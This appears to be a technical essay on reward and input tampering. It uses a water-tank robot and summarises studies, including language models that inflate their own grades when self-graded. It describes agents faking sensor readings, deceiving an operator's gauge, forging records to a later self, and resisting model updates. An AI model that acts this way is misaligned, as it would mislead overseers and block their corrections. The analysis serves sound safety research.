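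With a real reading, the robot pumps only if it sees "empty", and its expected result is $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times (0.82 - 0.2) = 0.76$. Without one, its best plan is to pump anyway, which gives $0.9 - 0.2 = 0.70$. The value of information is therefore 0.06. If the robot also scores 1 for a "full" reading, pressing raises its expected score for the reading from 0.5 to 1. It therefore presses, because this gain of 0.5 exceeds the 0.06 it loses by giving up the real reading. It would refrain only if a "full" reading scored less than 0.12.

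Even this small deterrent depends on the robot needing the reading to earn the inspector's award. If an agent is scored entirely on observations that it can fake at every step, it needs the real ones only to keep its ability to fake. The deterrent also disappears if the reward function has its own sensor, which is why Everitt and colleagues conclude that separate channels strengthen the net incentive to tamper.

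### Language models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, proved a version of the button result for POMDPs and tested the idea on language models. "Wireheading" is their term for manipulating the measurement behind a reward instead of doing the task. They assume rewards between 0 and 1 and three conditions:

- one action, $a_w$, always produces an observation worth the maximum reward of 1;
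- every task action, meaning one that affects observations only by changing the world, earns at most $r_{\text{task}}$ on average, which is below 1;
- the agent can take $a_w$ in every state.

An agent that always takes $a_w$ earns 1 at every step, for a total of $1/(1-\gamma)$ with discount factor $\gamma$. An agent that takes a task action now and acts as well as possible afterwards earns at most $r_{\text{task}} + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The difference is at least

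$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \left(r_{\text{task}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) = 1 - r_{\text{task}} > 0.$$

For the tank, $r_{\text{task}}$ is 0.9, so pressing earns at least 0.1 more than not pressing. This holds for every discount factor, so a more patient agent would still press. It may not hold if pressing has a cost, if the button is sometimes out of reach, or if the agent can earn the full reward through honest work.

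Africa and Ting compared three conditions. In "Control", the model wrote an answer and the reward was an external score of it. In "Honest", the model wrote an answer and then graded it between 0 and 1, but the reward was still the external score. In "Selfgrade", the reward was the model's own grade. Honest and Selfgrade used the same two-step prompt and differed only in the reward, so any difference in their results should come from using the grade as the reward and not from self-grading itself.

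They trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. They scored summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much of the wording matches a reference summary. Each run had 500 rounds of reinforcement learning over 100 examples and updated a small set of added weights.

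On summarisation, Llama's reward under Selfgrade rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. Under Control, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting also measured grade inflation, the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, it was about 0.92 under Selfgrade and 0.55 under Honest. For film reviews, it was about 0.20 under Selfgrade. Under Honest, it was near zero or negative for both film reviews and arithmetic.

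So more than half of the inflation on summaries occurred without any incentive. Some of it may come from the scale, since a good summary can use different words from the reference and get a low ROUGE score. The difference between the conditions, about 0.37, is a better measure of the reward's effect.

The self-grading task also differs from the tank because the robot has to choose between pressing and pumping, while a model can write a good answer and still give itself a grade of 1. Under Selfgrade, the quality of the answer doesn't affect the reward, so the lemma predicts high grades but not bad answers. Mistral's accuracy on arithmetic stayed at 0.75 while it inflated its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and the manipulation as additive sources of reward. A simpler explanation is that Mistral could already do single-digit arithmetic and nothing in the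 training discouraged correct answers.

The study covers two fairly small models and one very simple form of manipulation, and it doesn't report how many runs each figure is based on. Africa and Ting caution that larger models might resist inflating their grades or do it more subtly. They also doubt that separating grades from rewards will always be enough. A model could still have a reason to inflate its grades if it understands that they influence whether people deploy it.

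### Scoring the whole history

One way to keep a goal based on observations is to score the agent's entire record of actions and observations instead of the latest reading. The record shows whether the robot pressed the button, so the reward function can give no reward for a faked reading.

Everitt and colleagues show that a reward function of this kind can always avoid the input-tampering problem if some deterministic policy reliably does the task. The function gives reward only while the record shows that the agent has followed that policy. In their game of rocks and diamonds, it would reward an agent for stepping up, stepping right and then stopping, which puts the diamond in the goal area. For the tank, it could reward a robot for pumping three times and then waiting, which leaves the tank full with probability $1 - 0.2^3 = 0.992$.

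But a designer who can write this reward function already knows what the robot should do and could program it directly. Everitt and colleagues make the same objection. They want a function that detects when the task is finished and lets the agent find an efficient way to get there. Such a function is difficult to write when the agent can influence the observations that show whether the task is finished.

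A less restrictive rule for the tank would count a "full" reading only on steps when the robot didn't press the button. Pumping is then worth 0.54 and pressing 0, and the robot is free to choose when to pump. But the designer has to know about the button. If the robot discovers it can hold up the float with a stick, the rule counts those readings too. A more general rule would use the whole record to judge whether the tank is full, which would require a model of how the readings arise.

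Scoring histories doesn't protect the reward function itself either. If the agent manages to replace the function, it can receive reward for actions that the original would not have rewarded.

### Charging for the press

A designer who knows which action fakes the input can penalize it. With an empty tank and one step left, pressing with a penalty of $c$ is worth $1-c$, so the robot pumps if $c$ is above 0.46. If the tank is already full, the robot waits if $c$ is above 0.1. The penalty therefore has to be large enough for the situations in which acting without faking the input earns the least reward.

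In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested such penalties on trained agents. In a gridworld called DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It also has three internal "needs" that grow over time. It earns extra reward for relieving them, which it can do by seeing new views, picking up objects and opening or closing doors. Metoyer added an action that resets all three needs at once, which earns the agent reward without advancing the task.

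| Price per reset | Agents that learned the task, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 20 |
| 1 | 20 |
| No reset action available | 20 |

Unlike in the tank example, the best policy here solves the task even when resets carry no penalty. Metoyer calculated that the extra reward in an episode can never exceed 0.75, and that on every map he checked an agent could earn more by reaching the goal, with one or two resets on the way. The trained agents did not learn this policy.

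The penalty that would deter an ideal agent may therefore be a poor guide to what would deter a real one. Metoyer calculated that, on a simplified map, the best policy stops using the reset once the penalty for it exceeds 0.0114. He expected that at a penalty of 0.1 the trained agents would keep resetting and only about 3 in 20 would solve the task, but all 20 solved it. He tested no penalties between 0.01 and 0.1, and used only one learning algorithm.

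In this experiment the designer knew the tampering action in advance, and the training program subtracted the penalty directly. If the penalty instead reached the agent as part of its observation, a delusion box could remove it. Setting a penalty is also difficult when the agent can program the box freely, because someone has to decide which programs are harmful and which only make the agent's observations clearer.

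### Making the agent indifferent

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe ways to adjust an agent's reward so that the agent has no motive to influence a particular event. The designer can do this without understanding the original reward in detail.

In one example, a robot works at a concert. At the door, it can give wristbands to people who look old enough to drink, or check their ID, which reduces its reward. Later it serves drinks and gets a reward of 1 for each drink it gives to someone with a wristband. A human checks 1% of the people whose ID the robot didn't check, corrects any mistakes and penalises the robot for them. The robot gives wristbands to everybody, because its expected reward is then 0.99 per person, compared with about 0.50 if it gives them only to people who look old enough.

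Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event unriggable if the agent's choice of policy can't change its probability, whatever has happened so far. For example, a person's age is unriggable, but the agent can influence whether that person has a wristband. Armstrong and O'Rourke's methods either tie the reward to unriggable events or cancel what the agent would gain from influencing an event.

| Method | How it changes the concert robot's reward | What the designer must supply |
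|---|---|---|
| Policy counterfactual | Pays for serving people who would have a wristband if the robot had checked every ID | A default policy and a model that predicts what it would have led to |
| Causal counterfactual | Pays according to a person's real age, but only in cases that a human checks | A check that the robot can neither influence nor rule out |
| Effective disbelief | Pays as usual if a human checks and a constant amount otherwise | An unriggable event and a way to estimate from the record whether it happened |
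| Corrective reward | Adds a payment, when the robot moves from the door to the bar, that cancels its profit from extra wristbands | The time of the change and estimates of future reward before and after it |

Under the first three methods, the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are old enough. With the corrective reward, it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough and later serves anyone who has one. All four methods assume the agent knows the true model of its world. If it doesn't, the designer has to define the events and rewards in the agent's own model.

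An agent would also lose nothing by deleting the mechanism that gives it corrective rewards, because they are designed so that it expects no overall gain from them. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest making the rewards slightly favourable to the agent. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a similar reward that compensates an agent for being shut down. If this reward equals the value the agent expects once it has reached the shutdown button, the agent may still prefer a route that avoids the button. The paper suggests setting the reward to the value the agent would expect if it avoided shutdown.

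For the tank, the designer has to choose the event carefully. If the robot's whole goal is for the sensor to read "full", making it indifferent to whether the sensor reads "full" leaves it no reason to pump. The press is unsuitable as the event for effective disbelief because the robot controls it. Whether the button works is a better choice, since the robot can't change that. The designer gives the robot a constant score if the button works and the usual score for readings if it doesn't. The robot then plans as if the button didn't work. Pumping is worth 0.54 and pressing is worth 0.1, the same as waiting, so the robot pumps.

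This works only while the robot has some doubt about the button. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that the button is dead, pumping beats pressing by $0.1 \times (0.54 - 0.1) = 0.044$. At 0.1%, the advantage is 0.00044, which a learning algorithm could easily miss. If the robot is certain that the button works, every action earns the same constant, so it has no reason to prefer the pump.

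## Scoring the agent by the hidden state it infers

Suppose the tank robot scores 1 if the tank is full at the end, whatever the sensor reads. As before, the tank is empty and one step remains. Pumping subtracts 0.2 from the score and fills the tank with probability 0.8.

| Action | Worth if the reading counts | Worth if the water counts |
|---|---|---|
| Pump | 0.54 | 0.6 |
| Wait | 0.1 | 0 |
| Press the button | 1 | 0 |

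The robot now prefers the pump, though its model hasn't changed. The model still predicts that pressing will produce a "full" reading, but it also predicts that the tank will be empty afterward, and the goal depends only on the tank.

Pressing the button is worth exactly as much as waiting, so this goal doesn't penalise faking itself. The robot has a reason to avoid the button only when it needs the reading.

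### What an honest reading is worth

Suppose the robot can pump a second time, at the same cost, after seeing the reading that follows the first run. It can also hold the button down while the pump is running, at no cost.

After the first run, the robot assigns probability 0.8 to the tank being full. If it leaves the button alone, the sensor reads "empty" with probability $0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.26$. An "empty" reading raises the probability that the tank is empty to $0.18/0.26$, or 0.69. Pumping again then gains $0.8 \times 0.69 - 0.2 = 0.354$. After a "full" reading, the tank is almost certainly full and pumping again would lose 0.178, so the robot stops. The untampered reading is therefore worth $0.26 \times 0.354 = 0.092$.

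If the robot holds the button down, it is certain to read "full", so its belief stays at 0.8. Pumping again would lose 0.04 on average, so it stops. The plan is worth 0.692 with an unmasked reading and 0.6 with a masked one.

Releasing a jammed button is worth up to 0.092 to the robot. The robot also has a reason to guard against other people. If an outsider has a 0.2 chance of forcing the sensor to "full", the reading is worth only 0.074, so a lock on the button is worth up to 0.018. The designer doesn't have to add a rule about protecting sensors. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a POMDP does not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gain information, because most actions do both and the agent weighs the effects together.

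The value comes from the second decision. With belief $b$ that the tank is full, stopping is worth $b$ and pumping again is worth $b + 0.8(1-b) - 0.2 = 0.6 + 0.2b$. The better of the two is

$$V(b) = \max(b,\; 0.6 + 0.2b),$$

which switches from pumping to stopping at $b = 0.75$. An honest reading moves the belief from 0.8 to either 0.973 or 0.308. The average is still 0.8, but the two values fall on opposite sides of 0.75, so the robot can do something different in each case.

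### When the reading is worth nothing

A sensor that is right only 55% of the time gives the robot some information, but not enough to change its action. An "empty" reading would lower the robot's belief from 0.8 to 0.77, which is still above 0.75, so the robot would stop whichever reading it got. The reading is also useless if the robot has no chance left to pump, or if pumping carries no penalty and the robot would therefore pump again either way.

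In all these cases the robot is indifferent between an unmasked and a masked reading, so a small side benefit can determine which it chooses. If holding the button down saved 0.01 in electricity, the robot would hold it down. A designer who wants unmasked readings for other reasons, such as keeping a log for inspectors, can't rely on this goal to produce them.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) gives the general definition. An agent has an "observation incentive" for a variable if the best value it can obtain is higher when it sees the variable before deciding than when it doesn't. For the tank, the best value is 0.692 with the observation and 0.6 without it.

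Reviewers can sometimes rule out such an incentive without any numbers. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) draw the decision as a diagram of causes and effects. They then check whether the variable could carry information, beyond what the agent already sees, about any part of the score that the decision affects. In their example, a university predicts applicants' grades. An applicant's high school could carry such information because it influences the grades, but they can rule out gender because it has no influence on grades in their diagram. They prove that, for problems with a single decision, no other test based on the diagram alone could rule out more variables.

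As with the diagram for tampering, passing the test proves nothing by itself. The 55% sensor's reading passes, even though it is worthless to the robot.

Everitt and colleagues give a related rule in their work on reward tampering. If an observation can affect the score only through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only possible reason to influence the observation is to make it more informative. The rule covers the robot scored on water, which might clean the float but would gain nothing by jamming it. It doesn't cover the robot scored on readings, because the readings count towards its score directly.

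### Hibbard's two-step definition

The tank robot starts with a model that contains a variable for the water. An agent that learns its model has no such variable at first, so its designer can't write the goal as a function of one. Hibbard's solution in *Model-based Utility Functions* is for the agent to infer a model of the world from its history, then calculate utility from that model's internal states.

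Let $h_m$ be the agent's history up to now. The agent chooses the model

$$q_m = \arg\max_{q}\; P(h_m \mid q)\,\varphi(q),$$

where $P(h_m \mid q)$ is the probability that model $q$ would produce the observations in that history, given the agent's actions, and $\varphi(q)$ is the model's prior probability, which is higher for shorter programs. It then gives a possible longer history $h$ the utility

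$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q_m)\; u_{q_m}(h,z).$$

Here $z$ is one possible sequence of the model's internal states, and $u_{q_m}(h,z)$ is the utility of $h$ if that sequence occurred. For the tank, $z$ lists whether the tank was full at each step, and $u_{q_m}$ could be 1 if the tank is full at the end and 0 otherwise. The sum is then the probability that the tank is full at the end, given everything the robot did and saw.

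The subscript $m$ comes from Hibbard's later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). It shows explicitly that the agent uses its present model to score every future it compares. If the agent scored each future with the model it would hold by then, a plan could raise its score by changing the model. The same problem arises for goals scored on a stored belief.

Hibbard compares his agent to a person watching a film. She knows the film is make-believe, so what she sees doesn't change her beliefs about the real world. Similarly, an agent that knows it has overwritten its input doesn't treat that input as evidence about the world.

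### Three hidden variables and a delusion box

Hibbard's first example is a guessing game with a simple delusion box. The world has three hidden variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$, each either true or false. At each step they change as follows:

- $s$ becomes true if exactly one of the old $r$ and $v$ was true, and false otherwise. With probability 0.01 it takes the opposite value.
- $r$ takes the old value of $s$.
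- $v$ takes the old value of $r$.

The agent has two readings, $o$ and $p$, which normally show $s$ and $v$. It never sees $r$. Its action has four parts, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each also true or false. If $b$ is true, the readings show the values the agent chose for $c$ and $d$ instead of $s$ and $v$. Part $a$ is the agent's guess at $r$. The agent scores 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong, and its actions don't affect the three hidden variables.

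The agent doesn't know these rules at first. During a training period it has a different utility function, which makes it explore and learn a model. With $b$ off, the two readings usually repeat a cycle of seven pairs. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, so they can't represent all seven positions in the cycle.

The agent can also overwrite its readings for a few steps and then stop. When the real readings return, they are usually at the point in the cycle they would have reached without the overwriting. Something other than the readings must therefore track the position in the cycle, so the agent's model needs at least three hidden variables. Hibbard ran a short program over 1,458 combinations of simple rules and starting values, and only the rules above reproduced the cycle.

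The designer couldn't name $r$ before the agent had a model, so the goal refers to "the environment variable that is not observed", a description that fits exactly one variable in the learned model. After training, the agent switches to this goal.

The proof that it then leaves its readings alone is short. Let $P$ be the probability that $r$ is true, given the agent's history. A guess of "true" has expected utility $P$ and a guess of "false" has $1-P$, so the best guess is worth

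$$\max(P,\; 1-P).$$

This is 0.5 when the agent is completely uncertain and 1 when it is certain. The agent's model predicts that overwriting the readings will move $P$ towards 0.5 on later steps. Since overwriting brings no benefit, the agent keeps $b$ off.

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard adds that the agent will guess correctly on 99% of steps with honest readings and 50% of steps with overwritten ones. The first figure seems slightly too low, because $r$ is always the previous value of $s$, so an agent that saw the last reading of $s$ knows $r$ for certain. The rules imply that accuracy is 99% after one overwritten step. It falls to about 96% after seven in a row and 72% after seventy, and only then approaches 50%.

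The proof still works with these figures, but the agent has little incentive to preserve an individual reading. Overwriting one step lowers the agent's score on its next guess by 0.01 and has no effect after that, so any side benefit above 0.01 would lead it to overwrite the reading.

In Hibbard's second example, the goal concerns a variable that the agent does observe. The agent has to predict the variable's next value, which is random on one step in four and stays the same on the other three. With unaltered readings, the agent is right on the three unchanged steps and on half of the random ones, so it scores 0.875. With overwritten readings, it scores 0.5. A goal can therefore concern what a sensor shows without rewarding the agent for faking the sensor, because the agent has to match the variable in its model, and overwriting the reading doesn't change that variable.

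### How far the argument reaches

Hibbard acknowledges that he has two examples and no proof for a broad class of agents. Everitt and colleagues likewise describe his solution as covering specific cases. Hibbard also gives a general reason to expect it to work. To maximise utility, an agent has to sharpen the probabilities in its utility formula, which requires it to keep observing.

This reason fits Hibbard's examples better than it fits the tank. In the guessing game, utility is $\max(P, 1-P)$, so the agent does better whenever it is more certain, in either direction. The tank robot doesn't score higher for being more certain, and a reading helps it only to decide whether to pump again. Hibbard's agents have such a decision at every step, because they always have to guess. An agent that makes few decisions, or whose decisions don't depend on what it sees, has much less reason to protect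 its readings.

Hibbard acknowledges another limit. In a deterministic world, an agent that has learned an accurate model can predict everything and no longer benefits from observing. If the tank never leaked and the pump always worked, the robot would be certain after one run that the tank was full. He replies in the book that our universe is fundamentally random, so no agent can predict it perfectly.

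Randomness makes honest readings useful to the agent only if it affects something the goal depends on and the agent can respond. A robot whose tank almost never leaks has little use for its sensor, however unpredictable the weather is. If the robot checks the tank only once a month, it has no use for an honest reading on the other days.

### A state-based goal is also a goal on histories

The utility formula starts from hidden states, but the sum over $z$ averages them out, so the formula gives a score to each history of actions and observations. The table shows these scores, leaving out the cost of pumping, for a robot that starts with a belief of 0.5, takes one action and gets one reading.

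| Action | Reading | Score (probability that the tank is full) |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | "full" | 0.9 |
| Wait | "empty" | 0.1 |
| Pump | "full" | 0.988 |
| Pump | "empty" | 0.5 |
| Press | "full" | 0.5 |

Three of these histories contain the same reading, "full", but have three different scores. A "full" reading from the button scores no better than an "empty" reading after pumping. A goal defined only on observations has to give all three "full" histories the same score, because it ignores how the reading came about.

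A robot that maximises the expected score of its history chooses the same plans as one that maximises the chance of a full tank. For a plan $\pi$ and a utility $U$ on states,

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi) \sum_{s} P(s \mid h)\,U(s) \;=\; \sum_{s} P(s \mid \pi)\,U(s).$$

The left side scores each history the plan may produce and averages the scores. The right side averages directly over the states the plan may produce. The two sides are equal as long as the robot uses the same model to forecast histories and to score them.

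Hibbard's result doesn't contradict Ring and Orseau's argument that reward-seeking and goal-seeking agents will use the delusion box. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, he explains that their agents' utility depends only on observations, while his agent's utility also depends on actions. If it didn't, the agent couldn't take into account that some of its actions had cut it off from the world.

The important difference for a designer is therefore whether a goal takes account of how a reading arose. A hand-written rule that discounts button readings does so only for the tricks its author foresaw. A state-based goal relies on the robot's observation model instead, so once the robot has learned of a new trick, readings faked that way stop raising the score.

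The rewriting also works for goals that depend on a correctly computed belief. Everitt and colleagues note that a belief can't contain more information than the history it summarises, so a reward on histories can capture any task that a reward on beliefs can.

### When a state-based agent still fakes a reading

A state-based goal gives the robot a reason to protect its own evidence, but not other people's. Suppose an operator drains the tank whenever her gauge reads "full", and her gauge has the same error rates as the robot's sensor. The robot has pumped once, so the tank is full with probability 0.8. If the robot leaves her gauge alone, the water is still there at the end with probability $0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.08$. If it forces her gauge to "empty", that probability is 0.8. The robot gains 0.72 by deceiving her, while its own sensor stays accurate.

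Here the robot and the operator want different things, but even an assistant that shares the human's goal exactly may interfere with what the human observes. Emmons and colleagues start from the classic theorem that information never has negative value to a single decision-maker, who can ignore it. They prove that with two agents, the best joint plan sometimes requires the assistant to interfere with the human's observations, even when another action would have the same effect on the world without interfering.

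One reason is that the assistant may know something the human doesn't. Suppose only the robot can tell that the pump is overheating, and the operator sees only the gauge. If they have no other way to communicate, they could agree that a blank gauge means "leave the pump off". Blanking the gauge destroys a reading, but the warning may be more useful. In experiments by Emmons and colleagues, assistants with more private information had a stronger incentive to interfere.

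They also show that the theorem about a single decision-maker has a counterpart for two, if we judge the assistant's whole policy instead of each action. There is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy doesn't interfere, but that pair may require the human to send information to the assistant by an unnatural convention.

How people make decisions can give the assistant two more reasons to hide information. If a person chooses only by immediate results, the assistant may hide some information to learn what she wants from what she then chooses. This incentive disappears if she can tell the assistant her preferences directly. And if she makes more mistakes when she has all the facts, the assistant may withhold some facts to make her decision easier.

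**An agent may fake a reading to test a device**, because it may not know what a button does until it has pressed it. Suppose the tank is empty, the pump has fuel for one run, and the robot finds an unlabelled button. The robot assigns a probability of 0.3 to the button being a tap that is certain to fill the tank, and 0.7 to it only forcing the sensor to read "full". It can press the button, release it, take a reading, and pump only if the reading is "empty". This plan is worth about 0.67, compared with 0.6 for pumping straight away. If the button only forces the sensor, the robot has faked a reading, but it gets no credit for that and has no reason to do it again.

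Hibbard expects his agents to experiment in this way. In the guessing game, the agent overwrites its readings during training, which helps it discover that the world keeps changing even when the readings don't show it.

A state-based agent pursues what its model predicts, so an error in the model becomes an error in the goal. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots itself while trying to dry its hair. An agent can also learn a false connection by chance. In the guessing game, the random changes in $s$ might coincide with one of the agent's actions, leading it to conclude that the action causes them. Hibbard argues that this becomes less likely with more training.

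In the tank example, two faked readings are enough to mislead the robot. Suppose it knows that the tank is empty, assigns a probability of 0.1 to the button filling it, and assumes that the sensor works normally during a press. Each "full" reading then multiplies the odds that the button fills the tank by nine, from 1:9 to 1:1 to 9:1, so after two presses the probability is 0.9. The next time the tank runs dry, the robot will value pressing at 0.9 and pumping at 0.6, so it will press. More readings taken with the button down will only make it more confident, so to find the mistake it has to release the button and take another reading.

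## Keeping the estimate out of the agent's own reach

A robot that knows exactly how its readings arise can still end up with a false belief by tampering with its own memory. A belief-based goal may give it a reason to do this, because that goal depends on the probability of "full" that will later be stored. The robot has no such reason if its goal depends only on the water that its present model predicts. The two goals lead to the same choices as long as the memory works as designed.

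### Why the expected belief equals the forecast

Suppose the robot has belief $b$ and takes action $a$. Before it sees the next reading, it forecasts state $s'$ with probability

$$f(s') = \sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s).$$

After reading $o$, Bayes's rule gives the new belief $b'(s') = O(s',a,o)\,f(s')/\Pr(o \mid a,b)$. To find the belief that the robot expects to hold, weight each possible $b'$ by the probability of the reading that leads to it:

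$$\sum_o \Pr(o \mid a,b)\,b'(s') = \sum_o O(s',a,o)\,f(s') = f(s').$$

When the later belief is averaged over the readings, the probability of each reading cancels the denominator of Bayes's rule, and the probabilities of all possible readings in state $s'$ add up to 1. So for every action, the expected later belief equals the present forecast of the state that action leads to. Applying the same argument at each step extends the result to longer plans.

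For the empty tank, the forecast after pumping is 0.8. This is also the average of the two beliefs possible after a genuine reading: 0.973 with probability 0.74 and 0.308 with probability 0.26. If the robot presses the button instead, its forecast and its later belief are both 0. After the 0.2 penalty for pumping is subtracted, pumping scores 0.6 and pressing scores 0 under both goals, so the robot gains nothing by pressing.

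Even a robot with a wrong model makes the same choices under either goal, including the same mistakes. But the robot must later know which action it took, because the proof uses the same $a$ in the forecast and in the update. Only the update may change the stored belief.

### Scores that aren't averages

The equality is about the average belief, so it applies to the average score only if the score is linear in the belief. *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions* (Molloy, 2026) gives the same condition for a reward on beliefs to define an ordinary POMDP, which is that the reward must have the form $\sum_s b(s)\,r(s,a)$.

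A threshold doesn't meet this condition. *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (2021) describes a reward that an agent gets for locating a visitor only when the probability of the most likely location is above a set value. Suppose the tank robot has a similar goal: after pumping once, it scores 1 if its stored probability of "full" ends up above 0.75. If it takes a genuine reading, it succeeds with probability 0.74. If it holds the button down, its belief stays at 0.8, so it always succeeds.

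This robot jams its sensor even though it updates correctly, remembers the press and leaves its memory alone. It avoids evidence that might lower its belief, though it isn't deceived about the tank. With a threshold of 0.95, it would need the unjammed reading, because a belief of 0.8 would no longer be enough. A designer who turns the belief into a "task done" signal should check whether the chosen threshold gives the robot a reason to jam its sensor.

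Some designers want high uncertainty. Molloy mentions covert and privacy-preserving control, where the reward is highest when the belief is spread evenly over the states. Such rewards are usually concave, so a reading can never raise the expected reward for the resulting belief and will often lower it.

### A false note to a later self

Now suppose the robot can edit its records. The tank is empty. The robot presses the button, reads "full", deletes the record of the press and leaves a note that it ran the pump. Its later self starts from the 0.8 that pumping would have given, treats the reading as genuine and calculates

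$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.9}{0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1} = 0.973.$$

The belief-based goal gives this plan a score of 0.973, compared with 0.6 for honest pumping. The state-based goal gives the plan a score of 0 because the robot's current model predicts that the tank will still be empty.

The equality fails because the robot forecasts with "press" and its later self updates with "pump". Deleting the record without leaving a note wouldn't raise the robot's belief here, because the later self would remember an empty tank, assume it had waited, and attribute the "full" reading to sensor error. If the robot had started with a belief of 0.5, deleting the record alone would raise it to 0.9.

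Making the later self more suspicious doesn't solve the problem. If it thinks the note has only a 50% chance of being true, the note and a "full" reading together support a belief of 0.41, so forging is worth 0.41. But the later self is just as suspicious of the same note from a robot that really pumped, so the value of pumping falls to 0.19. In general, if the note and a "full" reading support a belief of $x$, forging is worth $x$ and pumping is worth $0.74x - 0.12$, which is always less. If the later self ignored such notes altogether, the robot would gain nothing by forging one, but it would still have no reason to pump.

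The self-grading language models that Africa and Ting trained can report a high grade without believing it, whereas the tank robot has to mislead its later self.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe a deliberately simple agent with the tank robot's weakness. One part tries to form accurate beliefs, and another uses those beliefs to track how well the agent is doing. If the second part becomes much more capable than the first, it may try to fool the first. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that treating these parts as separate agents with their own goals isn't very realistic.

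One proposed way to stop an agent from hacking whatever issues its rewards is to have it rate the predicted outcome of each plan with its current evaluator. The unhacked evaluator then rates any plan to hack it, so the hack itself doesn't raise the plan's rating. A state-based goal applies the same approach to beliefs.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies this approach for agents that can rewrite their goals. In one example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. The paper concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of modifying itself and evaluates the future with its current utility function. This result assumes that self-modification doesn't affect the agent's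 beliefs about what it will observe, so it doesn't cover the false note, which changes the agent's belief but not its utility function.

### Wireheading from outside and from inside

Xu and Hubinger distinguish two kinds of agent that people describe as wireheading. An agent with an observation-based goal changes its observations, for example by building a virtual reality. An agent whose goal depends on its internal states changes those states, for example by putting wires in its brain. They add that the second agent may also fake its observations to change its internal states, while the first typically has no reason to alter them.

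The equality implies that an agent with a belief-based goal can't expect to gain by faking an observation that it will remember faking, provided its internal state is a correctly updated belief and its score is linear in that belief. It would have to alter its memory as well. This limit doesn't apply to an agent that values inner peace, because a pleasant virtual reality may calm it even if it knows that the scenery is fake.

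Xu and Hubinger doubt that "wireheading" is a useful category. An agent that wireheads is pursuing the goal it has, and judged by that goal, an agent that cares about the outside world might seem to be the one making a mistake. A designer learns more from a statement of which variable the score depends on and which actions can change that variable than from the term "wireheading".

### Belief-based rewards that use the present model

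Everitt and colleagues propose belief-based rewards as a solution to input tampering. Their agent uses its current predictive model to work out which beliefs would follow from its future actions and observations, and it scores those beliefs rather than whatever will be in its memory. The table compares this design with the other two goals and includes the cost of pumping.

| Plan, with an empty tank | Score from predicted water | Score from beliefs predicted with the present model | Score from beliefs later stored |
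|---|---|---|---|
| Run the pump | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Press the button | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Press, delete the record, leave a false note | 0 | 0 | 0.973 |
| Write 1.0 into memory | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The present model calculates the belief from the press that really happened, so the false note doesn't affect the score. A reviewer who sees "belief-based reward" in a design should therefore ask which model produces the belief and which record of actions that model uses.

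Another difficulty with the design is that the reward function receives only numbers, with no information about what they represent. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that is 90% confident that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One predictive model may store this as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent changes from the first model to the second and the reward function stays the same, the agent's goal is reversed.

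Suppose the tank robot's reward function uses the first of the two numbers, which is the probability of "full". After an update, the first number is now the probability of "empty". If the tank is empty, waiting scores 1 and pumping scores $0.2 - 0.2 = 0$, so the robot leaves the pump off, although nothing has changed in the tank. This can happen without tampering, because further training can also change how a model stores its beliefs.

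### Planning for a change of model, or ignoring it

Everitt and colleagues call an agent "time-inconsistent" if it would choose differently at different times because its reward function or model has changed. Some of the agents they compare take such changes into account when planning, and others ignore them.

Suppose an update will swap the two stored numbers before the robot can pump. A robot that plans for the change predicts that its later self will leave the pump off. By its current standard, that future is worth 0, while keeping the old model is worth 0.6, so it would accept a loss of up to 0.6 to block the update. Everitt and colleagues' Claim 8 is that such an agent may have an instrumental goal of preserving its predictive model. If the robot also plans for changes to its reward function, it could instead allow the update and change that function to match.

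This protects the model from the agent's own tampering, but it could also make the agent resist people who want to correct the model. In this example the robot would be right to object, because the update would reverse its goal. But an agent that judges updates by its current model may also object to good ones.

If a robot ignores the update to its model, it plans as if its present model will choose all its later actions. It therefore values the future at 0.6 either way, and has no reason to interfere with the update. Claim 9 is that such an agent has no instrumental goal of influencing the predictive model. The agent must also assume that its later selves won't use their new models as information about the world. Otherwise, it might alter a model to give them information.

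Both claims assume that the reward function is fixed and that the predictive model is private, meaning that the model and its beliefs affect the world only through the agent's actions.

In the example, the update still happens, and the tank stays empty because the later robot leaves the pump off. An agent that ignores changes to its model has no motive to damage or protect the model. If an easier way of running the pump also happened to corrupt the model, the agent would choose it. Claim 9 rules out a motive for tampering but still allows tampering as a side effect, which is why it is compatible with the condition Everitt and colleagues set in 2016, that an agent should anticipate the effects of modifying itself.

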